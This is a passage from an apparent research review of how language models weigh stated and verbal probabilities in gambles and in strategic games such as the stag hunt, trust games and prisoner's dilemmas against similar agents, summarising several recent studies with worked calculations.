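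All of these gambles had even odds, so the study shows how models respond to payoffs but not to probabilities. A model that ignored the stated probability and treated every gamble as a coin flip would get the same score. The researchers acknowledge this restriction and point out that low probabilities of extreme outcomes matter most for safety. The 12.5% threshold in the 9/8/1 stag hunt is also well away from the 50% tested here.

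### Probability weighting

People don't distort all stated probabilities equally. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, the weights are too large for small probabilities and too small for large ones, as *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) explains. A common formula, which Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, fitted to two small models, is

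w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ).

If φ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, the formula produces the human pattern. With φ = 0.6, for example, it gives these weights:

| Stated probability | 1% | 5% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.8% | 13.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 78.5% | 90.6% |

The weights for 5% and 95% add up to only 92%. Under the original theory, a chooser could therefore prefer a gamble that is worse in every respect. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version, removes this problem. For a gamble with two gains, it applies the formula to the probability of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one.

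In the stag hunt, a 5% chance of an adversary means a 95% chance of a good partner, which this chooser treats as 78.5%. The chooser therefore values the stag at 1 + 8 × 0.785 = 7.3, less than the sure 8, although its expected payoff at the stated probability is 8.6. With no other aversion to risk, the chooser switches to the sure 8 when the chance of an adversary reaches 1.7%, rather than at 12.5%, where the expected payoffs are equal.

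In the token gamble, the same chooser would look only mildly cautious, with a certainty equivalent of 8.3. A second chooser could treat all probabilities correctly and have the same certainty equivalent because its utility function is curved (the payoff to the power 0.79). In the stag hunt, that second chooser would switch at 10.8%. The two would get the same result on a test at even odds, although one tolerates six times as much risk of an adversary as the other.

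The example gamble in Liu and colleagues' prompt pays $200 with 30% probability and $100 otherwise. Probability weighting would also be hard to detect here, because the formula changes 30% only to 31.6%. An experiment needs probabilities near 0 or 1 to measure the distortion.

The experiment is also relevant to agents that act for users. The models judged the risk attitudes of 400 invented people, then chose between gambles as if they were those people. When asked directly, Llama 3 8B called 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women. When it chose for them, the fitted exponent of the utility function was 1.22 for both sexes, so its opinion of women had no visible effect on these gambles. That opinion did affect its choices in a simpler task, where it put an average of $5.11 out of $10 into shares for the women and $6.33 for the men.

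### Described and experienced odds

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) studied probability weighting in larger models, among other subjects. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, from which the chooser had to infer the probabilities. They also varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and what kind of explanation they asked for. They gave each model each prompt ten times.

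GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were trained to reason, chose almost like an agent that always maximises expected payoff. Their choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with that agent's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It was only 0.14 for people, largely because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value.

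Ge and colleagues used these choices to estimate a weighting parameter. Like φ, it is 1 when there is no distortion and lower when small probabilities get too much weight. The parameter was 0.13 for people and between 0.83 and 1.30 for the seven leading models when the prompt stated the odds. The conversational models in that group therefore didn't have a human-like distortion either. They differed from the reasoning models mainly in making noisier choices.

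Stating the odds made more difference to the conversational models than to the reasoning models. When the conversational models saw past payoffs instead, their choices moved much further from expected value and their weighting parameters spread to between 0.64 and 2.51, compared with 0.92 to 1.24 for the three reasoning models. An agent that has to learn from experience how often its partners cheat may therefore behave quite differently from one whose prompt gives the rate, especially if it is a conversational model.

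Training in mathematics seems to account for much of the difference between the groups. With stated odds, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B had a weighting parameter of 3.59, so it gave small probabilities far too little weight. The version trained for mathematics had a parameter of 1.03. An agent with the ordinary version's distortion would tend to treat a small chance of an adversary as hardly any chance at all, which is the opposite of the mistake people tend to make. Asking a conversational model to show its mathematics did not have the same effect as the training. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually moved its choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back.

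These parameters are rough estimates. The experiment used only three pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues warn that different combinations of parameters can fit the same choices. The estimate of GPT-5.1's loss aversion, the extra weight a chooser puts on losses, was 1,000, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Yet GPT-5.1 chose almost exactly like an agent with no loss aversion. The finding that reasoning models mostly follow expected value is much better supported than any single parameter estimate.

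### Varying the probability from 0 to 100%

Measuring a response curve requires testing many stated probabilities while holding the payoffs fixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in one of its tests of the axioms of expected utility theory, which are four conditions on preferences. A chooser who meets all four behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

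Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two options. To test this, the researchers checked whether a model gave the same answer when they swapped the order of the options. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. If a model prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both otherwise pay $10. This example is easy because the first gamble is never worse than the second.

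Under the fourth axiom, continuity, if one outcome is better than a sure thing and another is worse, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as the sure thing. In the sample question, the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and otherwise $10. The researchers raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points and checked that the model switched only once. The test for a monotone response is the same, except that it includes a second player.

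The test doesn't measure calibration, because its score counted only the number of switches. The prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so it should switch at p = 50%, where 10 + 20p = 20, but a model that switched at 20% would also have passed. Even a switch at exactly 50% would be weak evidence of calibration with these payoffs, because a model that gambles whenever it is more likely to win than lose would switch there too.

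Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering met the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-reasoning models in economic or game-theoretic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". Most of their detailed results come from small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so this conclusion may not hold for larger models with reasoning turned off.

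A second experiment offered models a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The prize was set so that the gamble was worth 5% to 15% more or less than the sure amount. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply between the two options where they were worth the same, and its estimated probability weights were close to the stated probabilities. With reasoning off, the models' choices often hardly changed with the gamble's relative value. In gambles that could lose money, some of the curves fitted to those models' choices implied that a larger loss made them more willing to gamble.

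Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when the prompt asked it to act as a frightened person, however good the gamble was. This may be obedience, since the model was playing the part it had been given. But the result shows that a model that is able to use the odds can still gamble at about the same rate whatever they are. A warning about adversaries might conceivably have a similar but weaker effect.

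The models also strongly preferred known odds. When offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most of them nearly always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. People tend to do this too, but less consistently. A model that plays safe when its prompt mentions an adversary without giving a probability may be showing the same preference.

### Fitting a theory to the choices

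If a model has a stable attitude to risk, a utility function estimated from some of its choices should predict the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They generated random pairs of gambles, fitted about nine kinds of utility function to each model's choices, and tried the best one on new pairs.

The best function predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, and 83% of those made by its Qwen2.5 counterpart. It predicted only 60% of the choices made by a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where guessing would get about half right. These differences did not show up in an earlier 13-question survey of the kind financial advisers use, which had rated all six models as average in risk tolerance.

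The result for the reasoning model seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who found reasoning models the easiest to predict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears in both studies. The model fitted to its choices had a correlation of 0.99 with them in Ge and colleagues' experiment, but predicted only 74% of them in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The choice of gambles may explain some of the gap. Many of Wang and colleagues' pairs had equal expected payoffs. A language model that compares only expected payoffs would be indifferent between the options in such a pair, so its answers there would look random even if it were perfectly coherent.

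A more general approach maps a model's preferences without assuming a particular utility function. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, any two of them determine the third, so each gamble can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one certain outcome at each corner.

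Expected utility theory makes a strict prediction about this triangle. Give $0 a utility of 0, $100 a utility of 1 and $50 a utility of m. If a is the chance of $0 and b the chance of $100, the expected utility of the gamble is

m(1 − a − b) + b = m − ma + (1 − m)b.

All gambles with the same expected utility therefore lie on a straight line with slope m/(1 − m). The slope doesn't depend on a or b, so the lines for different levels of utility are parallel. A more risk-averse chooser has a larger m and steeper lines. Under cumulative prospect theory, the lines are curved and fan out.

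Zhu and colleagues mapped Gemma's choices by having it choose between two random gambles, keeping the one it chose, replacing the other with a new random gamble, and repeating this 3,000 times. The gambles it chose most readily stayed in play longest. The resulting pattern didn't resemble either theory's prediction, but the researchers compared them only by eye and plotted prospect theory's prediction for only one set of parameters. Gemma also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence that one small, older model had no simple risk preference, though it is weak evidence about models that reason.

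### Cautious answers in the St. Petersburg game

An answer can look risk averse without coming from an aversion to risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* with the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Heads first comes up on toss n with probability 1/2^n and pays $2^n, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. Because the number of possible tosses is unlimited, the expected value is infinite, but people will typically pay only a few dollars to play.

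The researchers asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them named a finite amount, and the median was $10. This looks like human caution and would be coherent for a risk-averse chooser. For example, someone with logarithmic utility and $10,000 in wealth would pay up to about $14.

They then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers the expected value to $21. The chooser with logarithmic utility would still pay about $14, because the chance of getting past 20 tosses is about one in a million. But 26 of the 28 models now bid the expected value.

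The full game pays the same prizes as the shortened one and adds larger ones, so no attitude to risk can justify a higher bid for the shortened game. But the median bid for the full game was $10, and 26 models bid $21 for the shortened one, so at least eleven models must have bid more for the shortened game. The simplest explanation is that they bid the expected value when it is finite and otherwise choose a number that sounds reasonable.

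Other changes to the game had similar results. When the prompt said the player had $100 or $10,000, 13 of the models bid nearly all of it, and only 5 raised their bids moderately with wealth, as people do. Telling the models to imagine being human made some of them respond more like people, but about two-thirds of the response patterns did not change. Huang and colleagues turned reasoning off in most of the models, so the fallback may be less common when a model can first work out that the expected value is infinite.

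## Changes of wording, question and domain

An agent that stops relying on its partner when the chance of an adversary reaches 12.5% should do so however the prompt words that chance. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* found that three of four recent models gave almost the same answers to plain gambles at even odds, whatever the wording. Other changes have had larger effects. The experiments with those changes didn't vary the stated odds of an adversary, but they test whether models respond to odds as consistently as such a game requires.

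### Choosing and pricing

Suppose one bet has an 80% chance of paying $10 and another has a 25% chance of paying $32. Both pay $8 on average. An experimenter can ask a model which bet it prefers, or ask for the lowest price at which it would sell each one. That price is the bet's certainty equivalent, so the model should rank the bets in the same order either way.

This holds for any risk attitude. A chooser with square-root utility values the likely bet at $6.40 and the long shot at $2, so it picks the likely bet and asks a higher price for it. A risk-seeking chooser who squares the payoffs values the bets at $8.94 and $16, so it picks the long shot and asks a higher price for it. Probability weighting makes no difference, because each bet still has a single value, so none of these choosers would pick the likely bet and then ask more for the long shot.

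People often do this, a pattern called preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the research on it to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic.

An experiment in May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same pattern. It used 28 pairs of a likely bet and a long shot, and eight further pairs in which one bet was plainly better than the other. For each pair, the models answered three questions, one about which bet they preferred and two about the price at which they would sell each bet. They answered every question in a separate conversation with no memory of the others. The experiment used three prompt formats and the lowest and highest reasoning settings, with ten samples of each question under each combination, for a total of 25,920 calls.

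Write c for the share of choices that go to the likely bet, and v for the chance that the model's prices put the likely bet higher, counting a tie as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers choosing the likely bet but pricing the long shot higher, and the second covers the opposite. Suppose a model chooses the likely bet in 8 of 10 samples. It prices the long shot higher 60% of the time, the likely bet higher 30% of the time, and both equally 10% of the time. Then c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, with ties counted as half, so the inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%.

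The table gives the averages over the four models when the prompt wrote probabilities as decimals.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A rate of 48.4% would prove little on its own, because a model that answered at random would score 50%. The lower bound accounts for random answering. It is |c − v|, the least disagreement that the two shares allow, which is 45% in the example above. For a model that answers at random, c and v are both one half, so the bound is zero apart from sampling error. With ten samples per question, that error would average at most about 18%, well below the observed figures. Random answers would also produce both kinds of reversal equally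 often, but the models chose the likely bet and priced the long shot higher more than four times as often as they did the opposite.

The bound doesn't rule out every explanation based on noise, because a model may be noisier when it names prices than when it chooses. If it picks the likely bet 90% of the time and prices it higher 60% of the time, the bound is 30%, even though the model favours the same bet in most of its answers to both questions.

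Ties are a bigger problem. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected payoffs, and the experiment counted prices within 25 cents of each other as tied. If a model priced both bets at $8 and always picked the one more likely to win, its inconsistency rate and lower bound would both be 50%, although choosing either of two equally good bets is not a mistake. Models that calculate expected values are the most likely to name equal prices, so the 30.7% at the highest reasoning settings may overstate how incoherent the models were.

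Inconsistency was low when one bet was plainly better, so the models could compare bets. They went wrong mainly when they had to weigh a higher probability against a larger prize. The author suggests that a choice draws attention to the probabilities, while a question about price draws attention to the prizes because the answer is in dollars. According to *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman came to a similar view of people in 1990. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) instead explains people's reversals by how hard the options are to compare. The results for the plainly better bets fit both accounts, since those pairs are easy to compare and involve no trade-off.

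The author also considers that the models may have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal, which are famous enough to be in their training data. If so, less familiar kinds of bets should produce fewer reversals, but nobody has yet tested this on these models. Longer answers don't fully account for the improvement at the highest reasoning settings. Visible answers grew from 47 tokens to 452 on average, but Gemini's became slightly shorter and its inconsistency also fell.

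Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) found that people's choices followed a regular pattern, and so did their valuations, but the two patterns disagreed. If language models are similar, a model could have a coherent response curve that doesn't match the model's description of itself. For example, a developer might ask an agent what chance of fraud it would accept from a seller, much as Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people what chance of meeting a trustworthy stranger they required. The agent's answer would be a valuation, so it might not match the choices the agent makes when it deals with sellers.

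### Odds in words

Warnings often come without numbers. A prompt may describe a partner as "unlikely" to be an adversary, and the agent then has to judge how small a chance that word implies and weigh the risk against the payoffs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, measured the probabilities that seven models attach to words such as "likely". Each model chose between a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and an option described only in words, for example as "likely" to win $100. Because the prize is the same, a model should take the larger chance, whatever its utility function or probability weighting. The stated chance at which it picks each option half the time is therefore the probability it attaches to the word.

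The table shows some of the results, rounded to whole percentages, next to the values people gave for the same words in an earlier survey.

| Word | People | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| Likely | 80% | 50% | 46% | 65% | 5% |
| Possible | 60% | 4% | 4% | 55% | 5% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 20% |

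The lowest stated chance was 5%, so a figure below 5% means only that the model usually preferred a stated 5% chance to the word. The paper says all the models ranked the words reliably, but Qwen2.5-7B treated "likely" as a much smaller chance than "unlikely".

Models give quite different values when asked directly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to rate eleven expressions from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They rated "possible" at about 51, compared with 37 in the human studies the paper used, where people tend to split between values near zero and values near fifty. The two experiments tested mostly different models, which may explain part of the gap between 51% and 4%. But models may also give a word one value when naming a number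 and another when choosing, which would fit the preference-reversal results.

Tak and colleagues found that most models tend to avoid unknown odds, which could also explain the low values. A model with a strong tendency to do so might choose a stated 5% chance of winning over a "possible" win even if it interprets "possible" as 50%.

The two explanations predict opposite behavior when the partner may be an adversary. If "possible" means 4% to a model, a model told that its partner is possibly an adversary should hunt the stag in the 9/8/1 game, because 4% is below the game's 12.5% threshold. If the model dislikes vague odds, it should treat a vague chance of a bad outcome pessimistically and take the hare. Wang, Lin and colleagues used the words only for the chance of winning, so their measurements don't show which a model would do.

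Answers to direct questions suggest that models handle opposites better than people do. "Likely to be honest" and "unlikely to be an adversary" describe the same partner, so the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100. Petridis and colleagues found that they added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the words models used to express confidence in their answers with how often those answers were right. They found that models often use "possible" to express much less doubt than people do. An agent that passes on a warning to another agent in words may therefore convey a different probability from the one it received.

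Wang, Lin and colleagues then tested whether a model's risk attitude stays the same when words replace numbers. They fitted prospect theory to choices between 35 pairs of gambles, sampling each pair 256 times. For five open models, they repeated this with words in place of the numbers, chosen according to the values they had measured for each model. In Qwen2.5-32B, the exponent of the utility function stayed between 0.56 and 0.65, but the weight on losses relative to gains ranged from 0.95 to 2.01. Probability weighting changed most in some of the smaller models. The curve fitted to Mistral-7B's choices gives a 10% chance a weight of 19% with numbers, but 4% when words describe the riskier gamble.

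These shifts are hard to interpret because many of the words didn't match the numbers they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, the prompts described a 10% chance of one outcome and a 90% chance of the other as "somewhat likely" and "almost certain", which can't both be true of outcomes that exclude each other. When the researchers scaled the model's values for the two phrases to add up to 100%, the 10% chance became 32%. Some of the instability may therefore be a reasonable response to a confusing prompt. The prompts also told the open models not to reason, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it were free to do both.

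In an early version of the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B clearly violated monotonicity when the alternative to the gamble was "It's undoubtedly to win $100". As the stated chance of winning rose, the model should have switched to the gamble once, but it switched back and forth several times. The bad English may have contributed, but the phrase's meaning stayed the same while the stated chance changed.

### Renamed and reordered actions

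A prompt also has to name the actions and list them in some order, though neither the names nor the order affects the payoffs. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested the effects of both on three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker, against four computer opponents.

Renaming the actions without reordering them changed up to 21% of Qwen2.5-14B's choices in a single game, up to 19% of Mistral-Nemo's and up to 38% of OLMo-2-13B's. These figures exclude Dark Hex, a small board game in which the researchers could rename only some of the actions. Reversing the order of the actions without renaming them changed 21% of Qwen's choices across all the games, 19% of Mistral's and 27% of OLMo's. Repeating the test with nothing altered changed about 1% or less.

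The models' choices depended on more than which action came first. After the list was reversed, Qwen's usual choice was the same action in 82% of situations and the same position in only 13%. Reversing the list had a different effect in Liar's Dice, where players bid on the dice that both of them hold and the prompt lists up to twelve actions. There, OLMo's new choice matched neither its old action nor its old position in 76% of situations, and Mistral's in 90%.

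Stability under these changes isn't always a good sign. In Leduc poker, changing the order didn't change Mistral's action in any of 177 situations. But for any given set of available actions, Mistral also chose the same action whatever cards it saw. An agent that ignores the odds, and so has a flat response curve, would pass a reordering test in the same way.

The test ran at temperature 0, so it shows how often the decisions flipped but not how strongly the models had favoured them. The games also differ from a setting where the model is told the odds of facing an adversary, because the opponent was always trying to win and the model had to infer the hidden cards or dice. A related study, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), found that new labels and a new order hardly affected how well researchers could read the opponent's hidden card from a model's internal activity, but the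 models' preferences among the action letters did depend on which letters were used. This suggests that the labels interfere more with choosing an action than with working out the situation.

Experiments on games differ in whether they control for the effects of action labels and their order. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which includes a stag hunt, always called the actions A and B and listed A first. The effect of this is left as an open question in its appendix. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) drew the labels from six pairs of letters and shuffled the order each round. If a model favours one letter, as *Do Language Models Mix?* found in matching pennies, shuffling stops this from looking like a preference for an action. But shuffling also pulls the share of risky choices towards one half,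 which makes a response curve look flatter than it would with neutral labels. Reporting results separately for each combination of labels and order avoids this. Experiments that use meaningful names, such as "stag" and "hare", also need a version with neutral labels, because shuffling the order doesn't remove the names' associations.

### Drones, patients and investments

A developer who has tested an agent's risk-taking with investments may want to know whether it will take similar risks with patients. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people and six models three tasks with little in common. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4, and each did every task 100 times.

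In the first task, the model steered a drone across a grid with walls and an invisible wind. In the second, it watched a patient's vital signs and decided how urgently they needed care. In the third, it divided money among three assets after seeing their recent prices. Each time, the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), and related them to the ratings.

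They used a version of the logistic curve for ordered categories. If x is the danger rating divided by 100 and Y is the category of the decision, then

P(Y ≤ k) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θₖ − βx))),

where the numbers θₖ set the boundaries between categories and β sets the steepness. A more negative β means that decisions become cautious more quickly as the rating rises. The researchers measured a model's general level of caution separately, as the average category that the curve predicts over all ratings from 0 to 100.

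In every task, every model became more cautious overall as its own rating of the danger rose. The fitted curves can't show whether caution increased at every step, because curves of this kind can only rise throughout or fall throughout. If a model had grown bolder between ratings of 20 and 40 and more cautious after that, its fitted curve would still fall smoothly.

The level of caution carried over well from one task to another. The table lists the models in order of caution.

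| Place | Drone | Patients and investments |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| Second | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Third | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Fourth | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Fifth | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| Most aggressive | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

Without Grok 4, the order of the other five models is the same in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive of the six when piloting drones and the most cautious with patients and money. It was also the least predictable within a task. For patients it had rated as similarly at risk, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision every time.

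The steepness of the curves didn't carry over between tasks, so a model that responded more sharply than the others in one task might respond less sharply in the next. This is the more important result for an agent facing a possible adversary, because steepness shows how much the agent responds to the odds. For example, one agent might hunt the stag half the time whatever the odds, while another always hunts it when the chance of an adversary is below 50% and never above. Averaged over all probabilities, both hunt the stag half the time, so they have the same level of caution. But if the chance of an adversary rises from 40% to 60%, the second agent stops hunting the stag and the first doesn't change its behavior. A model's caution with investments therefore gives some idea of how cautious it will be with patients, but not of how much it will react when the risk doubles.

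The models estimated the ratings themselves instead of being given probabilities, so steepness is hard to compare between tasks. A rating of 60 for a market may not mean the same as a rating of 60 for a patient. If a model uses only the range from 40 to 60 in one task and the full scale in another, the same behaviour produces a steeper curve in the first. Sun and colleagues suggest that differences in the ratings and decision categories may explain part of the result. Stating the same probabilities in all three tasks would remove the problem with the ratings.

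The drone task is the least convincing of the three. The model rated the danger only after the flight, when it could see how many walls it had hit, so its recklessness may have raised the rating. The measure of caution is also odd because it counts moves up or down as corrections for the wind. The wind pushed the drone left or right, and a model might move up or down to get around a wall. Grok 4's reversal depends entirely on this task, so it may reflect how Grok 4 navigated the grid more than its attitude to risk.

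## Stated odds about the other player

Models that reason before they answer mostly use stated odds well when the odds describe a coin or a lottery. Experiments that state odds about another player are much rarer. The one closest to the case where the other player might be an adversary is from 2024 and tested models that are now old.

### A stated chance of betrayal

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts a trust game that Bohnet and Zeckhauser designed for people. The model gets $10 if it refuses to trust its partner, $15 if it trusts and the partner proves trustworthy, and $8 if it trusts and the partner betrays it. These payoffs are the same as in the original game, but this version specifies the probability that the partner is trustworthy. A partner who betrays the model counts as an adversary because the betrayal makes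 the risky action fail, even though the partner's motive is money, not malice. A risk-neutral model should trust until the chance of betrayal reaches about 71%.

The design also includes a matched gamble in which a second player still gets paid. In another pair of games, the model chooses between a sure sum and a fixed 46% chance of success, which depends on a person in one game and a gamble in the other. Comparing the versions shows whether the model treats the same chance differently when it is about somebody's behaviour.

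Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 trusted much as people do and that smaller models resembled people less. They based this on how models anticipate a return for their trust, how they perceive risk and how much they care about the other player's payoff. But a model can resemble people and still use the odds poorly. The people in the original experiment required a 54% chance of a trustworthy partner on average, compared with the risk-neutral 29%. A model with the same 54% threshold would refuse to trust at a 40% chance, even though trusting would pay $10.80 on average, more than refusing.

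The models also played 53 invented people, each with a name, an age and a job, so their choices may partly reflect those roles. Running the same games on current models without the roles would directly test how they respond to stated odds of facing an adversary.

### A stated degree of similarity

Kundu and colleagues measured whole response curves for nine models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. However, they told the models how similar the other player was, not how likely it was to be an adversary. Their main game was the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs to the model:

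| Model's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the partner does.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. The other agent also saw the score and was trying to maximise its own points. An earlier prompt had called the model "X% similar to your opponent". The researchers dropped it because some models took this to mean a general resemblance, others the chance of giving the same answer, and others the chance of drawing from the same distribution of answers. The longer wording narrowed the meaning but still didn't specify what a dissimilar agent would do.

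The score went from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with ten replies at each step. In each reply, the model gave a percentage for each action (a mixed strategy) instead of choosing one. An average of 70% cooperation can therefore come from seven replies of 100% and three of 0%, or from ten replies of 70%.

A higher score suggests that the partner is more likely to match the model's own cooperation, so a monotone curve here is one where cooperation never falls as the score rises. Six models had such a curve: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B. They never cooperated at 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

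The other three models behaved differently. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed the two actions at every score, and its cooperation rose only slowly as the score increased. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about how to choose when another player reasons as you do, and whether GPT-5.4 mini's flat curve is a mistake depends on which side is right. An example is a model playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself with the same prompt.

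Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results. The model's choice has no effect on the copy's choice, and defecting earns one point more whichever action the copy takes, so the model should defect. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected results, given that the model chooses it. Cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. The model can expect 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate.

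The similarity score makes no difference to a causal reasoner in this game, even at 100%, so its only coherent cooperation curve is flat at zero. GPT-5.4 mini produced this curve, and its explanations also follow the causal argument. In one reply at 100%, it worked out that defecting was better whatever the other player did and concluded that both players would defect. An evidential reasoner's curve is coherent if it switches once, from defecting to cooperating, as the score rises.

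A model's preference between the theories can change with training. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, one of the six models with monotone curves, on games against copies of itself. For each prompt, the training procedure sampled 16 replies, scored each by its average points against the other 15, and reinforced the replies that beat the group's average. A reply that defects can never score below that average and one that cooperates can never score above it, so the training favoured defection. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory was correct. It also agreed in 18 of 20 replies that cooperating with a twin was irrational, which it had never done before training.

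Training of this kind would presumably also make Kimi respond less to similarity scores. But the training games were artificial, and the note gives no estimate of how strong the effect would be when training commercial models. When asked which theory they preferred, the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose functional decision theory every time. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning, so the theory also recommends cooperating with an exact copy.

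### Where an evidential reasoner should switch

A model that treats a score of b as the chance that its partner will make the same choice still needs to decide what the partner does the rest of the time. In the explanations that Kundu and colleagues read, the model most often assumed that a dissimilar partner would act independently and defect. In a few, it assumed that the partner would do the opposite of its own choice.

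If a dissimilar partner acts independently, cooperating gains 1 point when the partner matches the model's choice (2 instead of 1) and loses 1 point when it doesn't. The average advantage of cooperating is

b × 1 − (1 − b) × 1 = 2b − 1,

so the model should switch at 50%. This is true whether the independent partner cooperates or defects, because cooperating costs 1 point either way.

If a dissimilar partner does the opposite, cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b. The two averages are equal at b = 75%.

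Since the scores went up in steps of ten, a model with a 50% threshold should first cooperate fully at 60%, and one with a 75% threshold at 80%. The six models reached full cooperation between those two scores, so the basic experiment can't distinguish the two interpretations. Risk aversion could also explain the later switches. If a dissimilar partner defects, cooperating is a gamble between 2 and 0, while defecting gives a certain 1. A player with square-root utility switches when the probability b of getting 2 satisfies b√2 = 1, which is at about 71%.

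Changing the payoffs separates these explanations. Two further versions of the game gave each player an extra 3 or 8 points whenever the other player cooperated, so mutual cooperation earned each player 5 or 10 points instead of 2. The table gives the score at which a model should switch under each explanation.

| Payoffs | Independent partner, risk neutral | Partner who otherwise defects, square-root utility | Partner who otherwise does the opposite, risk neutral |
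|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 71% | 75% |
| All multiplied by 3 or 10 | 50% | 71% | 75% |
| 3 extra points | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| 8 extra points | 10% | 32% | 55% |

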